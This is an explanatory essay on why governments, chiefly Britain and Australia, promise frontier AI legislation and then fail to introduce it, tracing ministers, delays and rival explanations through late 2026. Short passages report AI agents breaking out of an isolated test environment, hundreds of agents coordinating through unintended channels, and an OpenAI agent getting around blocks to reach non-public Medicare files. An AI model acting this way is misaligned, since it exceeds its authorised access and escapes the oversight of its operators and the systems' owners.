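# Why governments announce frontier AI legislation and then fail to introduce it

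## What does it mean to announce a frontier AI law and not introduce it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, mostly in the United States and China, make these models. During the 2020s, several governments promised to place legal duties on these developers, and some did. Others announced a law but did not introduce a bill, or introduced one and let it lapse.

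The United Kingdom is the clearest example. In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, King Charles told Parliament on 17 July, in a speech written by the new government, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements" on those developers. The government's programme that day included more than 35 bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), but no specific law on AI. The programme of 13 May 2026 had no AI bill either, as Jones noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026). Then on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea itself, arguing that independent testing before release should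 not become a legal duty because a country that required it could lose access to the newest models, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). By then, more than twenty-eight months after the King's announcement, the government had published no text of the promised law.

A government fails to introduce a frontier AI law, in the sense used here, if it announces the law and does not introduce it, even if it had a good reason to change its mind. The law might have been a bad one, or a good one at the wrong time. The Conservative government that left office in July 2024 had warned that even narrow binding rules could "quickly become out of date" if they came too soon, a passage that the law firm Slaughter and May quoted when Labour took over. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) records a different objection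 from Reynolds, that domestic legislation would not by itself remove the dangers. Either objection could be correct.

### What the promised laws would require

Proposals for frontier AI laws mostly draw on the same short list of duties:

- Access for testing. The developer lets outsiders, usually a state body, examine a model before release.
- A published safety plan. The developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.
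- Incident reporting. The developer tells an authority when something goes seriously wrong, or nearly does.
- Outside audit. Somebody independent of the company checks whether its claims about safety are true.
- A power to halt a release, which belongs to the state and which the developer must obey.

Two governments can both promise "a frontier AI law" and commit themselves to very different tasks. Any ministry can receive a company's safety plan, but to halt a release it needs staff who can judge a model, a statute that lets them act, and the willingness to act when the company and its customers object.

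The British promise was vague on this point. Neither the King's speech nor its briefing notes specified what the promised legislation would contain, so Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, recalled duties that Peter Kyle had described in February 2024, while Labour was in opposition. Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, had said companies would have to share test data with the government, tell it when they planned systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. As they describe it, his list included no power to halt a release.

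By late 2026 some members of Parliament wanted much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Five roughly match the list above, with "safety-proof evidence before release" instead of the safety plan. The committee also wanted definitions of acceptable harm, controls on models that developers use only internally, liability and redress for people harmed by a model, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. These are chiefly releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep.

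A law must also define which models it covers. One common way is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

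Any of these duties is a binding requirement if a regulator or court can enforce it with a penalty or an order. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which no authority can enforce as law. Some of the activity on the list already happens without legislation, which makes the difference easy to miss. Several countries have a safety institute, a state body that tests AI models and advises government but cannot compel companies. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October 2026 it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the AI minister told the Commons in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). AISI gets the models it tests by negotiation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has stated that "AISI is not a regulator".

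### From a pledge to a duty that someone can enforce

The order of the stages varies a little between countries, and governments sometimes skip consultation or a published draft. In Britain the full sequence looks like this.

| Stage | What happens | Who has a new legal duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | A party or minister publicly promises a law | Nobody |
| Consultation | The government publishes proposals and invites comment | Nobody |
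| Draft | Government lawyers write the clauses, and ministers may publish them early | Nobody |
| Introduction | A member of either House puts the text before Parliament | Nobody |
| Passage | Both Houses agree the text and the monarch assents | Nobody, except under clauses that start at once |
| Commencement | The duties take effect, often after ministers have made more detailed rules | Developers |
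| Enforcement | A regulator or court investigates, orders or fines | Developers, who now pay for ignoring the duty |

In Britain, the King's Speech lists the laws that the government means to pursue in the coming session of Parliament. Ministers write it and the monarch reads it out. A session usually lasts about a year, and any bill that has not passed by the end lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister, and it rarely becomes law without the government's help. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation, but the government has never introduced the AI bill it promised.

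The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a rough guide to how long a bill should take to go from announcement to introduction, because the same government announced it on the same day in July 2024. Ministers wanted the bill, and it still took nearly sixteen months to be introduced, on 12 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*. It was carried over into the next parliamentary session, and in October 2026 it was in the House of Lords.

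By that standard, an observer could infer almost nothing from the lack of a frontier AI bill in the summer of 2025, but rather more by December 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the cyber bill amends existing regulations from 2018. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that these already impose security and incident-notification duties on operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, so the drafters of an AI bill would have had to build a regime rather than extend one.

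The cyber bill also makes it harder to say whether the government has introduced a frontier AI law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October 2026, with consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, interprets the new clause very broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse.

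Even the route Smith describes, however, runs through essential services. If an energy company or a data centre relies on a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. That would be real power over some developers, but it would not be the promised law on developers of the most powerful models as such. A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee found that no framework existed. The amendment is probably a partial substitute for the promised law, so it is an overstatement to say that the British government did nothing in law.

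Introducing a bill binds nobody, but it is a sensible place to draw the line between promise and action. Until then, a government can simply never act on a promised law, without ever deciding to abandon it. Afterwards, there is a text that companies can attack clause by clause and other legislators can amend, and someone has to explain why if it is dropped.

The earlier stages can still change behaviour. Ministers sometimes use the prospect of a law, called a legislative threat, to make companies act before the law exists. A company may give a safety institute access to its models partly because it expects that refusing would lead to a law. The threat works only while companies believe it. It also gives a government a reason to keep promising a bill without introducing it, because if the threat has already produced most of what ministers wanted, the bill may seem like a lot of work for little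 gain.

### Four ways for a promised law not to arrive

Some governments announce a law but never publish a draft, which makes it hard to say exactly what they gave up. The British government, for example, promised a frontier AI bill but has published no clauses, though there has been a good deal of talk about its contents.

Other governments consult on a plan and then drop it. In September 2024 Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and users of high-risk and general-purpose AI, and in December 2025 its government set them aside. In this case the proposals and responses are available, so readers can at least check who objected to what.

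A bill can also reach the legislature and lapse. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. A government may choose to let a bill lapse, or an election or a change of leader may interrupt it. The debates usually help to show which happened.

Lastly, a legislature may pass a law and then postpone or weaken it. In May 2024, Colorado enacted duties for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and in August 2025 its lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026. The act covers particular uses of AI rather than frontier AI, but it shows that opponents can still contest a law's start date after it passes.

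The stage at which a law stopped is a clue to why it stopped. Drafting problems should stop or delay a law before it is introduced, so they don't explain well why a finished act's start date keeps moving. Organised opposition can stop or delay a law at any stage, which makes it harder to rule out.

### How to test an explanation

People have offered five explanations for why governments announce frontier AI laws and then don't introduce them: AI companies lobbied against the laws; governments feared losing investment or access to models; each government waited for the others; the laws were too hard to draft, or other business took priority; and safety institutes and voluntary commitments made legislation seem unnecessary. All five are plausible, and they can all be true together. Almost any of them can be made to fit a particular case, so it is not enough to show that one does.

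Timing is the easiest check, since a cause has to come before its effect. Reynolds gave loss of access as the reason in December 2026. That may well explain the refusal that month, but it explains the missing bill of 2025 only if ministers were already worried about access in 2025, which needs separate evidence. Drafting difficulty should instead show up as slipping dates, repeated consultations and narrower versions. If lobbying was the cause, the retreat should come after the companies' objections and ideally resemble them.

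The explanation for a change in position also depends on who changed. In February 2024 Kyle wanted a legal requirement for tests with independent oversight, and in December 2026 Reynolds opposed a legal duty of independent testing before release. Both are Labour politicians, but they held different posts under different prime ministers, Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham. Not everyone in Labour moved with the party's position. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the committee that published the ten gaps, answered Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. When one minister reverses a view after taking office, it suggests that something that came with the office, such as a briefing or lobbying, changed it, whereas a new minister's different view may reflect only a reshuffle.

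The most informative comparison is usually with governments that faced the same pressure and legislated anyway. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that reach frontier developers, though the same companies lobbied there. Anyone who explains the British case by lobbying therefore has to show what was different about Britain, where there was perhaps more pressure from companies or fewer people pushing for a law.

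Studying only the failures is misleading. Suppose ten governments promise a law, companies lobby all ten equally, and four legislate. Lobbying alone cannot explain why the other six failed, because the four that legislated faced it too. Someone who examined only the six failures would find lobbying in every one and might conclude that it was decisive.

The same reasoning applies to a single piece of evidence, which supports an explanation only to the extent that the evidence would be more likely if the explanation were true than if it were false. A minister who fears losing access to models will probably say so in an interview. But a minister who mainly wants to avoid a fight with large investors might give the same reason because it sounds better, so the interview makes the first explanation only slightly more likely. An internal paper from before the decision, weighing the loss of access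 against the benefits of a bill, would be much stronger evidence.

Even a careful comparison of these cases has limits. There are about as many explanations as well-documented failures, so nobody can work out how much each factor contributed. The comparison also leaves out governments that never promised a law, though some of them may have felt the same pressures earlier and kept quiet. Some cases are also still open. A British government could introduce a frontier AI bill in 2027, in which case a promise that now looks abandoned would only have been delayed.

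## What happened to the law the UK promised in 2024?

Ministers first planned to publish the promised AI bill before Christmas 2024. They delayed it to the summer of 2025, and then to the parliamentary session that began in May 2026. These dates come from newspaper reports that rely heavily on unnamed people in the Labour Party and the government, and none of them appeared in a manifesto or King's Speech. The reasons for the delays are therefore much less clear than the delays themselves.

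### The position Labour inherited

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government predicted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once people understood the risks better. Until then, it wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, such as safety and transparency, within their own fields. It would consider binding duties for the developers of the most capable models if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and if it doubted that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments. Even then, it wanted to be confident that a law would not hold back innovation too much.

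A government that applies this test can nearly always find an unmet condition. Leading companies did not agree to government testing of their models until November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, so three months later the government could hardly know whether they would cooperate.

Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Harper, who served in that government, still supported using existing regulators when the House of Lords debated AI regulation on 4 June 2026. But he also wanted a fairly short act that would give those regulators a duty to adopt the principles. He wanted it soon, and cited the Online Safety Act as a law that Parliament had talked about for too long.

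Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" without any of Sunak's conditions. The King's Speech about five weeks later was weaker, committing the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The speech named no bill and set no date.

The word "binding" had gone too, but that probably matters little, since requirements in legislation are normally binding. The change of verb matters more, because a government that promises to introduce a bill and doesn't has broken its promise, while one that promised only to seek legislation can say for years that it is still seeking it. People have since tended to merge the two commitments. In the June 2026 debate Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said that the King's Speech had committed the government to "binding regulations", but that commitment was in the manifesto.

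### A short bill before Christmas

The bill ministers planned in late 2024 was quite small. According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (24 February 2025), they had intended to publish it within months of taking office. It would have required companies to hand over large AI models for testing by AISI, and ministers meant it to address the fear that AI could become advanced enough to endanger humanity.

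AISI was already testing models that companies chose to share, so the bill would mainly have made sharing compulsory. The Guardian's account mentions no power to stop a release, so a company whose model did badly in the tests might still have been free to sell it.

It is unclear how much of this bill was ever written. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, appeared to suggest to MPs in December 2024 that the work was at an advanced stage. In February 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". The Guardian's unnamed Labour sources also disagreed, with one knowing of "no hard proposals" about the contents and another describing a version that had been ready for months but was now uncertain because of Donald Trump. Both could be right, since lawyers can draft clauses for a policy that ministers later reconsider.

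Three unnamed Labour sources told the newspaper not to expect the bill in Parliament before the summer. The delay was reportedly because, after Trump's election, ministers wanted to align themselves with the new American administration and were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Publicly, a government spokesperson instead said that ministers remained committed to legislation, were refining their proposals, and would launch a public consultation "in due course" so that the rules would keep up with the technology.

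Events at the time fit the reported reason fairly well. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice-President JD Vance attacked Europe's planned regulation of AI, and Britain sided with the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries had endorsed.

Kyle's evidence fits less well, because he gave it about a month after Trump won the election. Either ministers took a while to change their minds or Kyle was too hopeful. The three accounts also aren't independent, because they come from people in one party who were all briefed on the same plans. They may have been repeating a single explanation that was going round the government.

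### A bigger bill, at least a year later

On 7 June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill had been delayed further and would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several sources thought could come in May 2026. Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill covering copyright as well as safety, whereas in February ministers had been keeping copyright separate from the AI bill. An unnamed government source said ministers hoped to use the new bill to settle the dispute over whether AI companies may train models on creative work without permission.

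Members of Parliament still took the bill seriously. On 10 June the chairs of three Commons committees wrote jointly to Kyle about it and about a parliamentary working group on AI. Their letter was published by the Liaison Committee (2025), made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, which scrutinise government departments.

Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in February because they were worried about Washington and about investment, and in June because they wanted a bill that did more. A larger bill also takes longer, which would have suited a minister who still had the February worries, but the June report does not give that as the motive. As part of a larger bill, the testing duty, which had concerned only a handful of companies and one institute, now had to wait for rules that affected publishers, musicians and film-makers.

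Kyle had not introduced the bill when Starmer moved him to the business department in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. On 8 July 2026, Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee what she was proudest of from her first ten months (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She listed a £500 million fund for British AI companies, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, the ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in science and technology.

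Her list suggests that her main ambition in AI policy was for Britain to have more companies and hardware of its own. It is weak evidence that she opposed a bill, because she could not have claimed credit for one that did not exist.

### The missing bill of May 2026

Under the June 2025 plan, the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 should have included the comprehensive bill. It did not, and several peers asked in the June debate what had happened. Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the policy for "a weaker approach" based on regulation at the point of use.

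Regulation at the point of use applies when a hospital, bank or employer uses an AI system, and existing regulators can do much of it. The promised law would instead have applied to the company that develops the model. Lord Watson argued in favour of the law that some dangers arise during development, before there is any user to regulate. He gave the example of Claude Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of its dangerous capabilities. He argued that a less careful developer might have released it.

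Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, another Labour peer, asked when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, more than fifteen months after the spokesperson had promised one "in due course". A government that wants a bill but can't work out the details normally publishes some options and asks for comments. Ministers had not done that, which suggests that the bill was delayed because they had not decided whether they wanted it, although they may just have been busy with other things.

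Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, disagreed with the peers who thought the delay was a mistake. He argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Mythos showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. But that incentive only affects companies that want AISI's approval. He also thought that new rules would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments, and could make Britain lose its place as third in the world in AI.

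American policy had also changed since February 2025. In the week of the debate, Trump issued an executive order under which the federal government would review powerful new models before their release. Lady Alexander described the review as compulsory, while Lord Taylor of Warwick took it to be voluntary and urged ministers to go further. Either way, the administration that Labour had supposedly been trying not to offend was now arranging its own tests, which should have made a British testing duty easier to defend in Washington than a year earlier.

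Lady Alexander also asked whether ministers would make testing before deployment mandatory. Any work inside government towards compulsory testing had produced no bill by the time Starmer left office in July 2026.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, drafted a narrower private member's bill that would have made AISI an independent body set up by statute, with functions that included testing advanced models before and after deployment. The bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which private member's bills get parliamentary time. AISI was then a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and he warned that a future government could repurpose it or shut it down overnight.

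### Burnham abolishes the technology department

Seven weeks later the government broke up DSIT. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Kendall left the government on 20 July (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Burnham sacked Kyle in the same reshuffle, so both technology secretaries who had been responsible for the promised bill were out of government.

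The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, lists where DSIT's work went. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department, and science and technology to an enlarged business department. The document announces an AI Taskforce to drive the overall strategy and unlock opportunities for growth, prosperity and better public services, but it does not mention a frontier AI bill. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance as the taskforce's chair. He is the former science minister who had told MPs in February 2025 that there was no bill.

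Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government, and that experts' first reactions were divided. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it the attention it needed (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026).

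"Scattered" seems a fair description of technology policy in general, but frontier AI moved closer to the centre of power. The strategy and the institute were now in the same department, and Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). If Narayan had wanted to sponsor a frontier AI bill, it would have had a more senior sponsor than before.

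The reorganisation may have disrupted work on a bill in the second half of 2026, but it cannot explain why none was introduced in the previous two years, when DSIT still existed and was responsible for the promised bill.

### What Narayan said that autumn

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) did things their operators had not intended. In one incident, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported these incidents, and Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, describes them.

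The statement also lists the government's response, which included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. The response also included official guidance on using agents securely, money for cyber defence, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan proposed no law regulating the developers of frontier models, and argued that no country could address the risks alone.

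He told Parliament that existing security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This could support either side of the argument over a new law. If the known precautions are good enough, the government may not need a law to discover better ones. But the organisations running the agents had not followed enough of the official advice that already existed, which is a common reason for turning advice into a duty. A legal duty on companies alone, however, would not have covered AISI's own incident.

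On 16 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in The Times. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His denial covers only one letter in one week, so ministers may have been discussing a bill in some other way.

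#### The claim that copyright law already bars frontier models

Narayan was blunter at the Labour Party conference that autumn. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the standard kind there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

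Lawyers disputed the legal part of this claim. Breese quotes John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. The obstacle is that rights to the very large datasets such models need are difficult and expensive to obtain. Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the copyright owners.

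Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to the closest thing to a test case in the British courts. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, alleging that the company had copied its pictures for training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim.

The Getty case also shows why Narayan's argument would be a poor answer to calls for the promised law even if he were right about copyright law. Developers can train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain, as nearly all the companies the promised law was meant to cover already do. Copyright also depends on who owns the training data, not on whether the finished model is dangerous, so a developer that had paid for all its data would still not have to let anyone examine its model.

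Narayan's argument makes more sense against the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners wanted, since it is reasonable to ask what a British ban on building it would achieve if nobody can build it there. But he used the argument to explain why he would not bring in any bill. The argument also relied on a legal position that ministers had considered changing in early 2025 to let AI companies train on online material without permission.

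#### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

After the conference, Narayan sounded more open to a law. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, which the Cabinet Office published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also promised not to "look to law alone" but to rely on British scientific and technical expertise too.

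Narayan began the speech with the history of factory inspection. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, he explained, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate with just four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and praised AISI as an example of such expertise. The comparison is a good one, but it supports introducing a bill more than it supports waiting, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none.

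Narayan's statements that autumn left a law possible without committing the government to one. He did not say what would make legislation necessary. Sunak's government had at least published its conditions, so outsiders could check whether they had been met.

### The first week of December 2026

Pressure from Parliament continued in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to the risk. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain models among the gaps in British law. Two days later the government replied to the human rights committee by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is close to what the Conservatives had argued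 in February 2024.

On 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Three days later Burnham told MPs on the Liaison Committee that AI tools had enabled the attack. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

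Burnham also gave a broader warning. The day before, AISI had written to him about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. In the letter, which Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Its leaders also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun. If they are right, a government that waits to understand the risk before legislating may wait too long.

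Burnham's response was mostly international. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to agree on in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency. The guardrails were that people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good that stays out of the wrong hands.

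At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The recent Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He did not announce a frontier AI bill, although the guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks resemble duties that such a bill could contain.

Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with these principles. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister replied that some people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI".

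Business Quarter reports that Burnham, when asked directly about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation and gave no timetable for a domestic law. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the G20 summit in November 2027.

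His answer left open the possibility of a British law later on. Jonathan Reynolds narrowed that possibility on 6 December, when he rejected a legal duty of pre-release testing in the interview that Constantin reported. Even under Burnham's more open position, there is little time to legislate. If a bill has to wait for an agreement at the summit, the first King's Speech that could include it would probably be in 2028, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. The cyber bill took nearly sixteen months to go from a King's Speech to introduction. At that pace, a frontier AI bill would not reach Parliament before the election unless ministers had it drafted during the negotiations.

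## Where else were AI laws promised and then dropped?

Australia dropped its first plan for an AI law in December 2025, after one round of consultation, and eleven months later promised a different law aimed at frontier developers. Canada's AI bill sat in Parliament for two and a half years before it lapsed. China's cabinet, the State Council, twice put an AI law on its yearly list of planned legislation and then left it out. Only the second Australian promise is mainly about frontier AI. The others were for general laws that would also have covered a lot of ordinary software, so the comparison with Britain is a loose one.

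### Australia's ten guardrails

In January 2024, after a public consultation, the Australian government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. That September it published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The department had concluded that the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It noted that Australia had few rules on how companies develop AI, though it had such rules for gene and nuclear technology.

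The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish a process for who is accountable for what;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure a person can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output;
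7. let people affected by a system challenge the result;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. carry out an assessment showing that they comply.

Many of these duties suit a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications better than a company training a frontier model. None of the ten required organisations to report serious incidents to the government. But the department wanted organisations to prevent harm before a product reached the public, and the assessment in the tenth guardrail could have worked as a condition of release.

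The guardrails would have covered frontier AI through the definition of "high-risk". The department proposed to classify some systems as high-risk based on how badly their use could affect people's rights, health or legal position, among other things. General-purpose models would qualify separately, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department had not settled the scope of this second category, and asked whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model or only to those identified by an indicator such as a compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP or the advice of a scientific panel. The choice would have determined whether the law covered a handful of companies or a large part of the software industry.

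There were also three options for the legislation. Parliament could amend existing laws one field at a time, so that the medical devices regulator, for instance, would apply the guardrails to medical AI. It could pass a framework law that defined the guardrails once, with existing regulators still enforcing them. Or it could pass an AI Act for the whole economy. The last option suited frontier AI best, because a developer of general-purpose models belongs to no single field, and a regulator that covers only hospitals or banks might have no authority over it.

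This was a weaker commitment than the British manifesto pledge, since the department described the three routes as "options the Australian Government is considering". But the department had already concluded that voluntary guardrails were insufficient and was asking how to make them mandatory. The Minister for Industry and Science (2024), Ed Husic, announced a four-week consultation and told Australians who wanted stronger protections that "we've listened".

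The department also pointed to other countries as evidence that governments were moving towards regulation. Its examples included the AI bill it expected from Britain's new government and the one before Canada's Parliament, neither of which became law.

### Existing law as the alternative

In November 2024 a Senate committee on AI endorsed the most ambitious option, an economy-wide act, and wanted the list of high-risk AI to explicitly include general-purpose models. The Labor government won re-election in May 2025, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dropped Husic from the ministry and gave the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails. Husic was still arguing for an economy-wide act.

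The government published its decision on 2 December 2025 in the *National AI Plan* (Australian Government, 2025). The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the ten guardrails. It makes existing laws "the foundation" for regulating AI, leaves each regulator responsible for its own field, and announces an AI safety institute to test models and advise regulators. The government replied to the Senate committee in April 2026, about seventeen months after the committee reported, and referred it to the plan as a "coordinated, whole-of-system approach" (Australian Government, 2026).

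The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Much of Australian law is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to an act whatever tool someone uses. The Treasury reviewed consumer law and found that it protects buyers of AI products as it does other buyers, with only minor points to clarify. Existing regulators also know their fields, and the government can change a particular law quickly when it finds a gap. The government had already criminalised non-consensual deepfake material and was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps. A general AI act might have duplicated many of these protections and not taken effect for years.

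These examples, however, mostly concern what the plan calls downstream harms, the effects on people when somebody uses an AI system. The plan separates these from upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developer builds and trains it. For upstream risks, it offers research, testing and advice from the new institute, but no power to compel developers. The department had identified this gap in 2024. The plan reports no new evidence that existing law had closed it, so the government seems to have decided that the gap mattered less than it had thought, or that the drawbacks of filling it were too great.

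Both documents also cite public trust. In 2024 the department gave it as a reason for mandatory guardrails, and in 2025 the government gave it as a reason for mitigating harms under existing law. People can agree that distrust slows AI adoption and still disagree about whether a new act would reduce that distrust.

The government said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. Like the British promise to legislate wherever necessary, this statement included no test for deciding when more regulation is necessary.

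### From data centres to AI training

The government began to move back towards legislation about seven months later, at first mainly because of data centres. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese welcomed frontier AI investment. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) says the speech also gave a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

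*AI in Australia's interests*, a press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Companies could not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The release mentions verifying compliance with safety requirements but lists no safety duties for frontier models. The government separately promised to legislate a digital duty of care, which the Attorney-General's Department describes as making AI companies responsible for building in safety by design.

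In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a consultation on the standards. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) says Australia must not miss out on data centre investment, provided the investment does not raise energy bills or threaten water supplies. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, says the proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for frontier AI training.

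Australia had returned to the idea of binding rules before the public heard about the incident that Albanese later gave as the reason for his new frontier AI duties. But conditions on training in Australia would only affect companies that chose to train there. An American developer could avoid them by training at home and still sell its models to Australians.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with figures about Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The government said the agent got around blocks on the website and reached both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

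The direct damage was small. Albanese said that the agent had obtained no personal details, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data, which has since been made public, as aggregated. The larger complaint was that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, about three months later. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Marles found the delay and the unauthorised access "completely unacceptable", even though the effect on government systems was minor.

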